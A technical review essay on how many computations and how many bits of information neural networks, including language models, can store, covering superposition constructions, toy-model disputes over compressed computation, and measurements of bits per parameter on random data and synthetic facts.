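Language models do more than combine yes-or-no features. In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel generalised the idea from AND gates to arbitrary small networks. They aimed to embed $T$ small networks in one large network that could compute the output of any of them, as long as only $k$ were active on a given input.

If each small network had its own neurons, a large network of width $d$ would have room for $d/w$ small networks of width $w$. Bushnaq and Mendel concluded that sharing neurons raises the limit to about the number of parameters in the large network divided by $k$ times the number in each small one, ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, a network of width 1,000 has room for 250 small networks of width four if they use separate neurons, but up to $(1000/4)^2 = 62{,}500$ if they share neurons and only one is active at a time ($k =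 1$). This agrees with the counting argument, because the large network's weights have to contain a description of every small one.

Their proof contained a mistake, however. It placed each small network's internal vector in a random subspace of a large residual stream, where every small network overlapped slightly with every other. The noise estimate was correct for one layer, but the noise then grew far too much from layer to layer. A corrected version in 2025 drops the residual stream and contains the noise in three ways:

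- It copies each small neuron onto a few large neurons, chosen so that neurons from two different small networks never share more than one.
- It requires every small network to ignore weak inputs when it is inactive. Neurons that serve only inactive networks then stay at zero and pass no noise on.
- It reshuffles the neurons at every layer, so that the same networks don't keep interfering with each other.

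Noise can then travel only through neurons that an active network is also using. Active networks leak a little into inactive ones, and at the next layer some of this comes back as noise in the active ones. The mean squared error grows in proportion to the depth instead of exponentially. To keep even the worst error small, the number of small networks must stay below about

$$T \approx \frac{d^2}{k^2 w^2},$$

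again ignoring logarithms. The main conclusion therefore survived the correction, with a stronger dependence on $k$.

The returning noise appears only from the second layer onwards, because the designer can choose the most convenient arrangement for the first layer's inputs. An experiment with a single layer of computation therefore misses the largest source of error. The construction also keeps most neurons off, whereas about 20 per cent of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time. The designers argue that the two are compatible, because two ReLUs that are both on can together produce a flat response, which blocks noise.

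### A test with rotations

The designers then tested the construction by setting the weights of a network by hand. The network was 1,000 neurons wide and contained 557 small networks of four neurons each. Every small network had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own angle, five times in a row, but only if its on-switch was 1. The switch was a number that each layer cleaned with two ReLUs,

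$$\text{ReLU}(2a - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1.5),$$

which gives 0 for any $a$ below 0.25 and 1 for any $a$ above 0.75. The switches were necessary because a plain rotation also rotates noise, so it can't ignore weak inputs.

On average, the small networks beat a trivial guess for the first three rotations, or the first four when only one network was active. The worst of the 557 networks beat it for only two rotations when one was active, one rotation when two were active, and none when three were active.

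The theory predicted the errors well while they were small. But once the noise on an inactive switch exceeded 0.25, it got through the cleaning step and turned on neurons that should have been off. Those neurons added more noise, which turned on still more neurons. The designers call this a "seizure".

The 557 small networks are only a little over twice the 250 that would fit on separate neurons, and less than 1 per cent of 62,500. In the comments on the test, one of the designers said that the theory works when $T(w/d)^2$ is below roughly 0.004. In the test it was 0.0089. At this width, the threshold allows $0.004 \times 62{,}500 = 250$ small networks, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. The designer conceded that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition.

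Wider networks should do better, because the number of small networks the threshold allows grows with the square of the width, while the number that fit on separate neurons grows only in proportion to it. At a width of 10,000, the threshold would allow 25,000 small networks, ten times as many as would fit on separate neurons. This assumes that the threshold stays at 0.004, which nobody has tested at that size. The threshold also comes from one general-purpose construction, and a specialised one could do much better. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, mention a hand-designed network by Gibson that makes no errors, but only if exactly one small network is active.

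Still, the test is a reason to doubt that real models come close to $d^2$ independent computations. The test's designers suggest that language models may remember so much because their computations are shallow and not independent. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" have the same continuation, so one set of neurons could handle every text that ends in "Paris". One of the designers also reported very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 small into simple components. A layer rarely had more components than neurons, let alone the square of that number. These results are weak evidence because they were unpublished and concern a small model, but few other observations of real language models bear on the question.

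### What training finds

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Adler and Shavit report that their later work with Dan Alistarh found output channels in small networks after ordinary training. This gives their theory some support, though these were toy networks trained on tasks made of logic gates.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal-AND problem. The networks had 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons, and were trained to output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. Every neuron had a nonzero weight on every input, unlike in the sparse construction, where each neuron has zero weight on most inputs. Each weight took one of only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and $-0.25$ for the rest.

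For any two inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, class C has the negative weight for both, and classes B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, they output:

| Inputs on | A | B1 | B2 | C | $4(A + C - B1 - B2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
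| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but the probe averages over hundreds of neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is of order $k^2/d$. His formula for the sparse construction gives about $k/\sqrt d$, leaving aside constants and logarithms, so the dense circuit has less error when few inputs are active. The dense circuit appeared even in networks with enough neurons to give each AND its own. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce degenerate solutions, such as answering 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

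These experiments provide little evidence about the limit of $d^2$, because Newgas restricted only the number of neurons. The readout alone had ten million weights for 4,950 ANDs. The network also had a single layer of computation and noise-free inputs, so it did not have to block noise from earlier layers. Preliminary experiments reported by one of the designers of the corrected construction fit this explanation. Training produced dense connections in one-layer toy networks, but sparse connections when the inputs were noisy. Dense circuits may therefore be typical of first layers and sparse ones of later layers, though there is little evidence for this.

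### The dispute over compressed computation

The best-studied toy model of this kind comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, which were rarely active. A network that assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the others has an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, as if it computed all 100 functions with its 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, because its solutions seemed to depend less on how rare the inputs were.

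Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The model stored its 100 inputs in random, slightly overlapping directions of a residual stream of width 1,000, so the stream carried a little of every input into every output. The 50 neurons could lower the error by cancelling this mixture, a task separate from computing the ReLUs.

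There is strong evidence that the network's advantage over the simple solution depends on the mixing in the training targets. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the network no longer beat the simple solution. Increasing the mixing made the advantage grow, up to a point. A network that had learned with mixing fell back to the simple solution as soon as training continued without it. They could not fully explain the trained weights, but weights they derived from the mixing alone also beat the simple solution.

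Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the mixing and changed the loss. Training usually minimises the squared error, and they used the fourth power. Suppose a network can either ignore one of two features, with errors of 0 and 1, or share a neuron between them, with an error of 0.75 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 for ignoring and 1.125 for sharing, so ignoring wins. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so sharing wins. (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is largely a case of researchers correcting their own work.)

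With the squared error, the network again learned half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the simple solution's loss was 28 times the network's. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature has a code of five to seven neurons out of the 50, with weights of about 0.34 on those neurons and about $-0.02$ on the others. Each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codes. An active feature switches on its own neurons, and the output layer detects the combination. To check this, they took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another feature's code. For every pair with codes of equal length, the second feature had the largest output. A network built from the codes and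 three numbers (one weight inside the code, one outside it and a scale for the output) had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. Codes that they designed by hand worked equally well.

This is good evidence that training can find sparse codes much like those of Hänni and colleagues. But the network computes only twice as many functions as it has neurons, far fewer than the square of its width ($50^2 = 2{,}500$), and it too has one layer. The result also depends on the loss. Language models minimise the cross-entropy of the next token, not the squared error or the fourth power of the error, and nobody has shown whether this favours sharing neurons or ignoring rare features.

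### Geometry as evidence of computation

Circuits in large models are hard to find, but low interference between feature directions is not enough to show that a network uses them efficiently. Researchers sometimes compare the average squared interference between features with its theoretical minimum, the square of the Welch bound. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that closeness to this minimum is not a sign of learning, because random directions practically reach it too.

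Each feature has a leverage $h_i$ between 0 and 1, which is high if its direction is easy to tell apart from the others. The best linear probe for the feature picks up a squared interference of $1/h_i - 1$ from the other features combined. The leverages always add up to $d$, so the interference summed over all features is lowest when the leverages are equal, and its distance from that minimum measures how unequal they are. Three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane have a leverage of $\tfrac23$ each, which gives the minimum total of $1.5$. If one feature has an axis to itself and the other two share the second axis, the leverages are 1, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and the total is 2, a third above the minimum.

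Borobia and colleagues measured this ratio for 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the MLPs of one model. The ratio was 0.6 to 20 per cent above the minimum for all 40, whereas for random directions it was within 0.05 per cent of the minimum. For autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised model, it was only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent above. The uneven leverage therefore comes mainly from what the model has learned, and learned directions are worse than random ones by this measure.

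Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks of their own, and the choice of loss again made the largest difference. Training on the fourth power of the error produced ratios of about 1.0002, while training on the squared error produced ratios of 19 to 32. The higher ratios are probably due to ignored features, which have almost no leverage, so their interference terms become huge. For the networks trained on the fourth power, they also calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes unreadable in the worst case, even with the best linear probe and cutoff. This number rose with width, reaching about 10.5 at a width of 400. That was only 18 per cent higher than for an untrained set of directions, down from 42 per cent in the narrowest networks.

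## Measuring storage in bits with random data

A model's memorisation capacity is the number of bits of arbitrary data that its weights can hold. The counting argument limits this number. The worked examples so far assumed 2 bits per weight. Experiments with random data suggest that this was a reasonable guess, though perhaps a low one.

### Why the data must be random

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unintended memorisation, which is information about a particular training set, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data. The two are hard to separate on ordinary text. For example, a model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" may have memorised that exact sentence or learned the fact from other sentences.

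To remove generalisation, they trained models on sequences of tokens drawn independently and with equal probability from a fixed vocabulary. The only general fact to learn from such data is that all tokens are equally likely, and no sequence contains information about another. A model that predicts its training sequences better than chance must therefore have stored information about them.

The measure comes from data compression. An arithmetic coder, a standard compression program, can use a model's predictions to encode a sequence $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the sequence. This is the sequence's code length. Without a trained model, a sequence of $S$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ takes $S\log_2 V$ bits. For $N$ training sequences, the memorised information is the difference:

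$$M = N\,S\log_2 V \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr).$$

Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 2,048. Since $2048 = 2^{11}$, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits to encode, so the model has memorised $704 - 64 = 640$ bits. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 1,024, it will almost never reproduce the sequence, but it still saves one bit per token, or 64 bits in total. The measure therefore includes partial memorisation that a test of verbatim recall would miss.

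Someone who received the weights and the codes could reconstruct all $N$ sequences, so the weights must contain the saved bits, which the codes leave out. Adler and Shavit use the same reasoning in their story of Alice and Bob.

Even perfect memorisation can't save all 704 bits. The probabilities of all possible sequences add up to 1, so a model that has memorised $N$ sequences equally well can give each a probability of at most $1/N$. The code length for each is therefore at least $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand sequences. These bits encode the first token or so, before the context identifies the sequence.

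### The plateau at 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained each model on random datasets of increasing size. With little data, a model memorises nearly everything, so $M$ grows in proportion to the dataset. Once the dataset passes a certain size, $M$ stops growing, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. It was about 3.6 bits per parameter across their models. The version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, has the same figure.

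At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits. A thousand sequences contain 704,000 bits, so the model can store all of them. Ten thousand sequences contain about 7 million bits. The model can store roughly half of that, or 360 bits per sequence on average.

The models trained on random data had about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, with 1 to 8 layers and widths from 32 to 512. The paper used its larger models, with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, only to test whether one can tell that a given passage of text was in the training data. Applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to GPT-3 therefore means extrapolating to a model nearly 9,000 times larger than any trained on random data.

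Numerical precision made little difference to storage capacity. Models with 16-bit weights stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models with 32-bit weights stored 3.83. Doubling the number of bits per weight raised capacity by only 9 per cent, which is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't pack many labels into the digits of one weight.

Morris and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most. Their models had also not finished learning the largest datasets, even after a million training steps with 2,048 sequences each. The counting argument sets the upper limit at 16 or 32 bits per weight, so the true capacity of these architectures could be anywhere between the measured figures and that limit.

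### Text after the capacity is full

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise until their capacity is full. With more text, unintended memorisation falls and the models begin to generalise. The loss on new text rises as the dataset approaches the model's capacity and falls again once the dataset exceeds it, a pattern known as double descent. A plausible reason is that a full model can reduce its loss further only by storing what many passages have in common, which takes fewer bits per passage.

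Large language models are well past this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could store 630 billion bits, which is about two bits for each of its 300 billion training tokens. A random token from its vocabulary would carry nearly 16 bits.

Models don't seem to need to fill their memory to generalise, though. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, which follows a simple rule. For the prime 113, the answers in the training set contain about 43,000 bits. By their own, lower estimate of capacity, a model with 55,000 parameters could memorise all of them. However, models with estimated capacities well above the size of the data still generalised immediately. Only even larger models grokked, meaning that they memorised the training set first and generalised later.

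Song and Ye attribute this to the relative speed of memorisation and generalisation. Larger models memorise faster, so above a certain size memorisation finishes first. The model size at which the two measured learning times crossed was strongly correlated with the size at which consistent grokking began, although it was typically about 48 per cent higher. A model with spare capacity will therefore not necessarily fill it with memorised examples.

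### From parameters to width

A layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it adds about $43d^2$ bits of capacity. At a fixed depth, capacity therefore grows with the square of the width.

Morris and colleagues varied width and depth separately, and report the bits per parameter for models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers at widths from 32 to 256. Most shapes were near the average, but some of the extreme ones were noticeably lower, including the one-layer model with a width of 256 and the eight-layer model with a width of 32. This supports the idea that $P$ matters more than shape, as long as the shape is not too lopsided.

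The experiments directly support a law in the parameter count $P$. They are weaker evidence for the square of the width, because the models are so small that the embedding matrix holds a large share of their parameters. With a vocabulary of 2,048, this matrix has $2048d$ entries, and a single layer has more than that only if $d$ is above about 170. When the width rises from 32 to 256, its square grows 64-fold, but the parameter count grows only about 17-fold in a one-layer model and about 42-fold in an eight-layer model. A law in $P$ therefore implies a law in the square of the width only for models whose layers hold most of the parameters.

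Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, provide a cleaner test. Their sequences are 100 random bits long, so the vocabulary has two entries and the embedding matrix hardly matters. They kept the depth fixed, at either 1 or 12 layers, and varied the width through the number and size of the attention heads. At both depths, the number of memorised sequences grew as a power of $P$ with an exponent of about 1, and hence roughly as the square of the width. The exponent was about the same at three points in training.

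How much a model stores depends on where its parameters are as well as how many it has. Nguyen and colleagues varied the width of the MLP separately in another set of one-layer models. The loss was much worse when the MLP was narrower than the residual stream. Making the MLP wider than the stream improved the loss only marginally, so the extra parameters added little storage, at least within the experiment's 50,000 training steps.

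In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the quadratic law. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise $N$ random associations, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. As $N$ rose from 45 to 49,920, the necessary width grew only like $\log N$, which would make the capacity exponential in the width.

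Most of the information must have been stored in the embedding matrix. At the largest size, the model had a width of 19 and only 4,617 parameters in its layer, while the associations contained about 700,000 bits. If the layer had stored them all, it would have held roughly 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit weight can hold. Every subject had its own token, so the embedding matrix had more than 16,000 rows and 99 per cent of all the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest sizes, with signs of levelling off.

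So the result is consistent with a capacity linear in $P$, but $P$ was no longer proportional to $d^2$, because the vocabulary grew with the data. Basareh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the logarithmic law holds for an embedding matrix of fixed size. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also gives evidence that embeddings store information, since models with frozen random embeddings needed a width of 512 for a task that models with trainable embeddings learned at 128.

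### Why other measurements are lower

Later measurements on random data range from about 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) closely repeated the original experiment, training all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters on the same kind of random sequences. The model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found for 32-bit weights, so most of the spread probably comes from how researchers trained the models and scored the results.

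Nguyen and colleagues measured only about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for 12-layer models. One likely reason is that they made some sequences much more common than others. The $k$th most common sequence appeared with a probability proportional to $1/k$, following Zipf's law. In the 12-layer runs, the most common of the 100,000 sequences appeared about four million times and the rarest about 42 times. In the training runs of Morris and colleagues, each sequence in a set of 100,000 would have appeared about 20,000 times.

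The scoring was also coarser. Nguyen and colleagues counted all 100 bits of a sequence as memorised if the model predicted at least 90 per cent of them correctly, and none otherwise. The loss was still falling at the end of training, and they had not tuned the learning rate for each model size.

Song and Ye found 0.785 bits per parameter (95 per cent interval 0.766 to 0.825) in tiny models with two layers, widths from 10 to 22, and between about 5,500 and 21,000 parameters. Each example consisted of four random tokens and a random label from a vocabulary of 115. The measurement counted only the 6.8 bits in each label, although a model must also use some of its weights to tell the inputs apart. In the sequences used by Morris and colleagues, the model has to predict every token.

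Song and Ye's training settings also hinder memorisation. They used dropout, which sets a random 20 per cent of the values inside the MLP to zero during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. They also used strong weight decay and stopped each run when the loss had not improved noticeably for 100 passes through the data. These choices suit a study of grokking, where the measured capacity serves as a common scale for comparing models. Song and Ye did not measure how much each choice lowers that capacity, and they describe their maxima as amounts that training achieved, not as an upper limit.

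Tan and colleagues mainly studied adapters, small sets of new weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. In the LoRA method, each adapted matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$ (up to a constant factor), where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and $r$ is the adapter's rank. A rank-1 adapter for a square matrix of width $d$ has $2d$ trainable parameters instead of $d^2$. Adapters on the 2.2-million-parameter model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. A rank-1 adapter on the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits for each of its 1.15 million trainable parameters.

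That last figure, 2 bits per parameter, counts only the trained parameters. It is not the capacity of Qwen2.5-1.5B as a whole, because almost all of Qwen's own weights were frozen and stored none of the random data. Tan and colleagues also call it a lower bound, because the adapter was still learning when training ended. Storage per parameter also varied with where the adapter was placed. Of two small-model adapters with almost the same number of parameters, the one on the MLP matrices stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one on the attention matrices stored 2.03.

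### How bad measurements show in the curves

Tan and colleagues' intermediate results show the main ways the measurement fails. The table gives the share of the available bits that a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model of the same family, had stored at different points in training.

| Sequences | Bits available per trainable parameter | Stored after 2,000 steps | After 4,000 | After 8,000 | After 16,000 | Bits stored per parameter at the end |
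|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.0 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 1.01 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 | 77% | 86% | 91% | 93% | 1.91 |
| 3,200 | 4.1 | 28% | 40% | 48% | 54% | 2.22 |
| 6,400 | 8.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The run with 800 sequences reached the maximum possible storage almost at once. Identifying one of the 800 takes about 10 of the 704 bits in each sequence, so no model could store more than 98.6 per cent. The dataset therefore limited the result to 1.01 bits per parameter, and the adapter could clearly have stored more.

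With 3,200 sequences, the adapter was still learning at the end of the run. When Tan and colleagues continued training, measured storage rose from 2.22 bits per parameter to 2.39 after 32,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000. On the small model, which was small enough to train for 256,000 steps, measurements at 16,000 steps were 14 to 34 per cent below the final ones. To avoid underestimating storage, one can plot the measurements against training time and see whether each doubling still adds much. On the small model, the last doubling added 2 to 7 per cent, less than earlier ones.

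Song and Ye found that the time needed to memorise a random dataset grows exponentially with the fraction of the model's estimated capacity that the dataset fills. By their formula, a dataset that fills 10 per cent of capacity needs about 37 passes through the data, and one that fills 50 per cent needs about 3,100. Their data only go up to 51 per cent, so the formula may not hold closer to the limit. But it explains why short training runs can fit small datasets perfectly and still lead to an underestimate of capacity.

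Basareh and colleagues raise a related objection to Morris and colleagues' use of a fixed number of training steps. With a fixed batch size, doubling the dataset halves the number of times the model sees each sequence. The curve can then flatten because training is too short, even if the weights could store more. If so, longer training should raise the plateau but leave the measurements for small datasets unchanged, much as in the first and third rows of the table.

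A false plateau could also grow with model size, because larger models memorise faster. A straight line through the plateaus of many models therefore doesn't prove that training was long enough. The results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the growth with $P$ is more reliable than the bits per parameter, because their exponent stayed near 1 while the models were still learning.

Testing too few dataset sizes leaves the peak of the curve unknown. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Tan and colleagues used 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 sequences, which gave 0.96, 1.84 and 2.00 bits per parameter. The largest dataset gave the highest value, so a still larger one might have given more. A convincing curve includes at least one dataset beyond the peak, or several that give nearly the same value.

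The zeros in the last row of the table come from the way Tan and colleagues score each sequence. Their measure is clipped, which means that it replaces negative values with zero:

$$m(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; 704 - \text{code length of } x\bigr).$$

Qwen2.5-0.5B was pretrained on ordinary text, so before any adapter training it gives random sequences an average code length of 1,068 bits, which is 364 bits more than the chance level of 704. An adapter has to remove this excess before the measure rises above zero. With 6,400 sequences, training lowered the code length even of unseen random sequences to about 840 bits, so the adapter had learned a good deal about random tokens in general. But no training sequence got below 704 bits, so the clipped measure was still zero. A sudden drop to exactly zero at large dataset sizes is the sign of this problem, and the code lengths show whether the adapter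 was learning.

Clipping is defensible in principle because the clipped total overstates the stored information by at most one bit per sequence. A sender could use that extra bit to indicate whether the model's code or the plain 704-bit code follows. Clipping could also count random fluctuations as memorisation. Tan and colleagues checked for this with 1,024 unseen sequences, which scored below 0.25 bits each in every run on the small models.

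Song and Ye didn't clip, so their measure has the opposite weakness. A few confident mistakes can pull the curve down and even make the total negative. A model that gives one correct label a probability of $2^{-100}$ loses about 93 bits on that example, which cancels almost 14 perfectly memorised labels.

The frozen part of a model can also limit how much an adapter can store. Tan and colleagues measured only 0.71 bits per parameter for an adapter on a randomly initialised model, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained one. The random model's output layer had such small weights that no token could get a probability above about 2 per cent, so the adapter could save at most about half of the 11 bits per token. After they added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. The initial gap therefore doesn't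 show that storage depends on pretrained features.

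## Measuring storage in bits with facts

Random tokens are a clean test of storage, but facts are closer to what language models learn from ordinary text. Researchers who invent the facts can also calculate how much information they contain. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) did this with biographies of imaginary people. Each piece of knowledge consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Anya Briar Forger", "birth date" and "October 2, 1996".

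### Turning biographies into bits

Suppose a model has to learn facts about 16 people. Their names come from a list of 1,024, and each person has one of 8 birth cities and one of 32 employers, all drawn at random. A city takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits to specify and an employer takes $\log_2 32 = 5$, so the two facts take 8 bits per person, or 128 bits for all 16 people. Learning which names are in use takes roughly another $\log_2(1024/16) = 6$ bits per person, or 96 bits, for a total of 224. A model with 100 parameters that learned all of this would store 2.24 bits per parameter.

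Partial knowledge counts too. If the model gives each person's correct employer a probability of one quarter, specifying the employer takes only 2 more bits, so the model has stored 3 of the 5 bits. The measure adds up the loss only over names and values. It leaves out words such as "She completed her education with a focus on", which could introduce anyone's degree.

In general, if $N$ people have names from a list of $N_0$ and each person has one of $S_0$ possible combinations of values, a model that has learned everything has stored about

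$$N \log_2 \frac{N_0}{N} + N \log_2 S_0$$

bits. In the main dataset of Allen-Zhu and Li, $N_0$ is 160 million. The values are a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a pronoun, which together take 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also mention the city where each person works, but this adds nothing because the employer determines it. For 100,000 people, the names add 10.6 bits each and the total is 5.8 million bits. For 10 million people, the names add only 4 bits each, because a larger share of the list is in use, and the total is 516 million bits.

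Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weights must contain at least this much information, apart from small terms, and they prove a corresponding limit for models that have learned the facts imperfectly. The data must be random because the proof, like Adler and Shavit's argument, gives no limit for a single fixed set of biographies.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. They controlled the number of exposures, meaning how often each fact occurs in training, regardless of wording. Each attribute had 50 sentence templates and the sentences came in random order, so the training data could include a thousand biographies of the same person without repeating one exactly.

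After 1,000 exposures, the best models on each dataset stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the dataset contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned nearly all of it. The best models also stored at least 2 bits per parameter on a second kind of dataset, whose values were random strings, as the researchers varied the length and number of the strings and the size of the vocabulary.

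Other conditions changed the result considerably. The table gives approximate peaks, some of them converted from the ratios in the paper.

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| The same, with weights rounded to 8 bits after training | 2 |
| The same, with weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, 32 experts in each layer | 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
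| 100 exposures, no MLPs | less than 0.7 |
| 100 exposures, seven eighths of the text is junk | 0.05 |
| The same, with a special token before each useful text | 0.5 |

Rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantisation) shows how much of their precision the model needs. Eight-bit weights that hold 2 bits of knowledge each are at a quarter of their theoretical limit. The drop in storage capacity at 4 bits may partly reflect the rounding method, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need quantisation during training.

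After 1,000 exposures, the LLaMA and Mistral architectures stored about as much per parameter as GPT-2, and so did a GPT-2 with no MLPs. The latter fits Nichani and colleagues' finding that attention matrices can also store facts. After only 100 exposures, however, LLaMA and Mistral could store 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this to their gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of neuron values together and learn more slowly.

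A model can store a fact without being able to answer questions about it. To test for this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models further on questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of the facts they had memorised. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work, models that had seen only one fixed biography per person could recite it but answer almost no questions about it.

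### Whether the ratio holds across shapes

The quadratic claim requires the bits per parameter to stay about the same as width changes. Allen-Zhu and Li report that they do, "irrespective of depth or width". One of their models had 2 layers and a width of 1,280, and another had 16 layers and a width of 512. They have about 44 million and 52 million parameters, counting by the usual formula and adding an embedding matrix for the 3,275 tokens that occur in the biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, they can store about 87 million and 104 million bits. The wide model stores slightly less, even though the square of its width is more than six times as large. Storage therefore follows the parameter count $P$, and grows with the square of the width $d$ only if depth stays fixed.

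This is better evidence for the limit set by the square of the width than the random-data experiments of Morris and colleagues, whose small models had a large share of their parameters in the embedding matrix. Here the embedding matrix contains about 10 per cent of the wide model's parameters and 3 per cent of the deep model's, so most of the facts must be stored in the layers.

The agreement between shapes is approximate. One-layer models stored somewhat less, especially at 100 exposures, and the range from 1.8 to 2.3 allows differences of about a quarter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only one model per dataset with 1,000 exposures and 2 million people or more, so they didn't compare shapes at the largest sizes.

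The mixture-of-experts result is another reason to use $P$ instead of $d^2$. A layer in these models has $68d^2$ parameters, compared with $12d^2$ in a standard layer. Even with capacity per parameter reduced by a factor of 1.3, it can store more than four times as much as a standard layer of the same width, although each token passes through fewer than a tenth of its parameters.

### Real facts and the cost of Wikidata

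Real facts often have patterns that invented ones lack. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used a table of 10 million companies with fields such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They trained models with up to 500 million parameters and counted a fact as memorised only if the model produced the exact value. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on while still memorising 95 per cent of them. Because they measured capacity in facts rather than bits, their results can't confirm the figure of 2 bits per parameter.

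Lu and colleagues found that capacity grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with at most 38 million non-embedding parameters predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million. They varied the models' size more than their shape, so the results support a law in $P$ but don't isolate the effect of width.

The number of epochs (passes through the data) had a large effect, which they fitted with

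$$C = C^* - a\,e^{-bE},$$

where $C$ is the capacity after $E$ epochs, $C^*$ is its final value, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Capacity levelled off at about 1,000 epochs, much like the 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments. As a check, they gave a model 10 per cent more facts than the predicted $C^*$, and it still couldn't memorise them accurately after 3,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35 epochs, models hardly ever reached the 95 per cent standard. They may still have learned some of the facts, since this standard ignores partial success.

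Lu and colleagues also tested whether models save space when one fact follows from another, and found that they mostly don't. Learning to get from a company to its registration number and back took about as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. The same was true of two companies' longitudes and the difference between them. Models did save space when two attributes of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type. By the counting argument, facts that follow from others need almost no extra bits, but these small models often used extra capacity for them anyway. A count of stored facts can therefore include the same information several times.

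Lu and colleagues projected that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters outside its embeddings, or about 67 per fact, and 100 epochs of training to memorise Wikidata, a public database that then held about 15 billion facts. They concluded that memorising all public facts was almost implausible in ordinary pretraining.

That projection dates from June 2024 and extrapolates to a model more than 3,000 times as large as any trained for the study. A model of that size is no longer remarkable, since by 2026 developers had released the weights of Kimi K2.5, with about 1,000 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1,600 billion. The need for 100 epochs remains a problem, because rare facts don't appear that often in ordinary training text. Later research has paid more attention to frequency. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), for example, models factual recall as a function of model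 size and how often a topic occurs.
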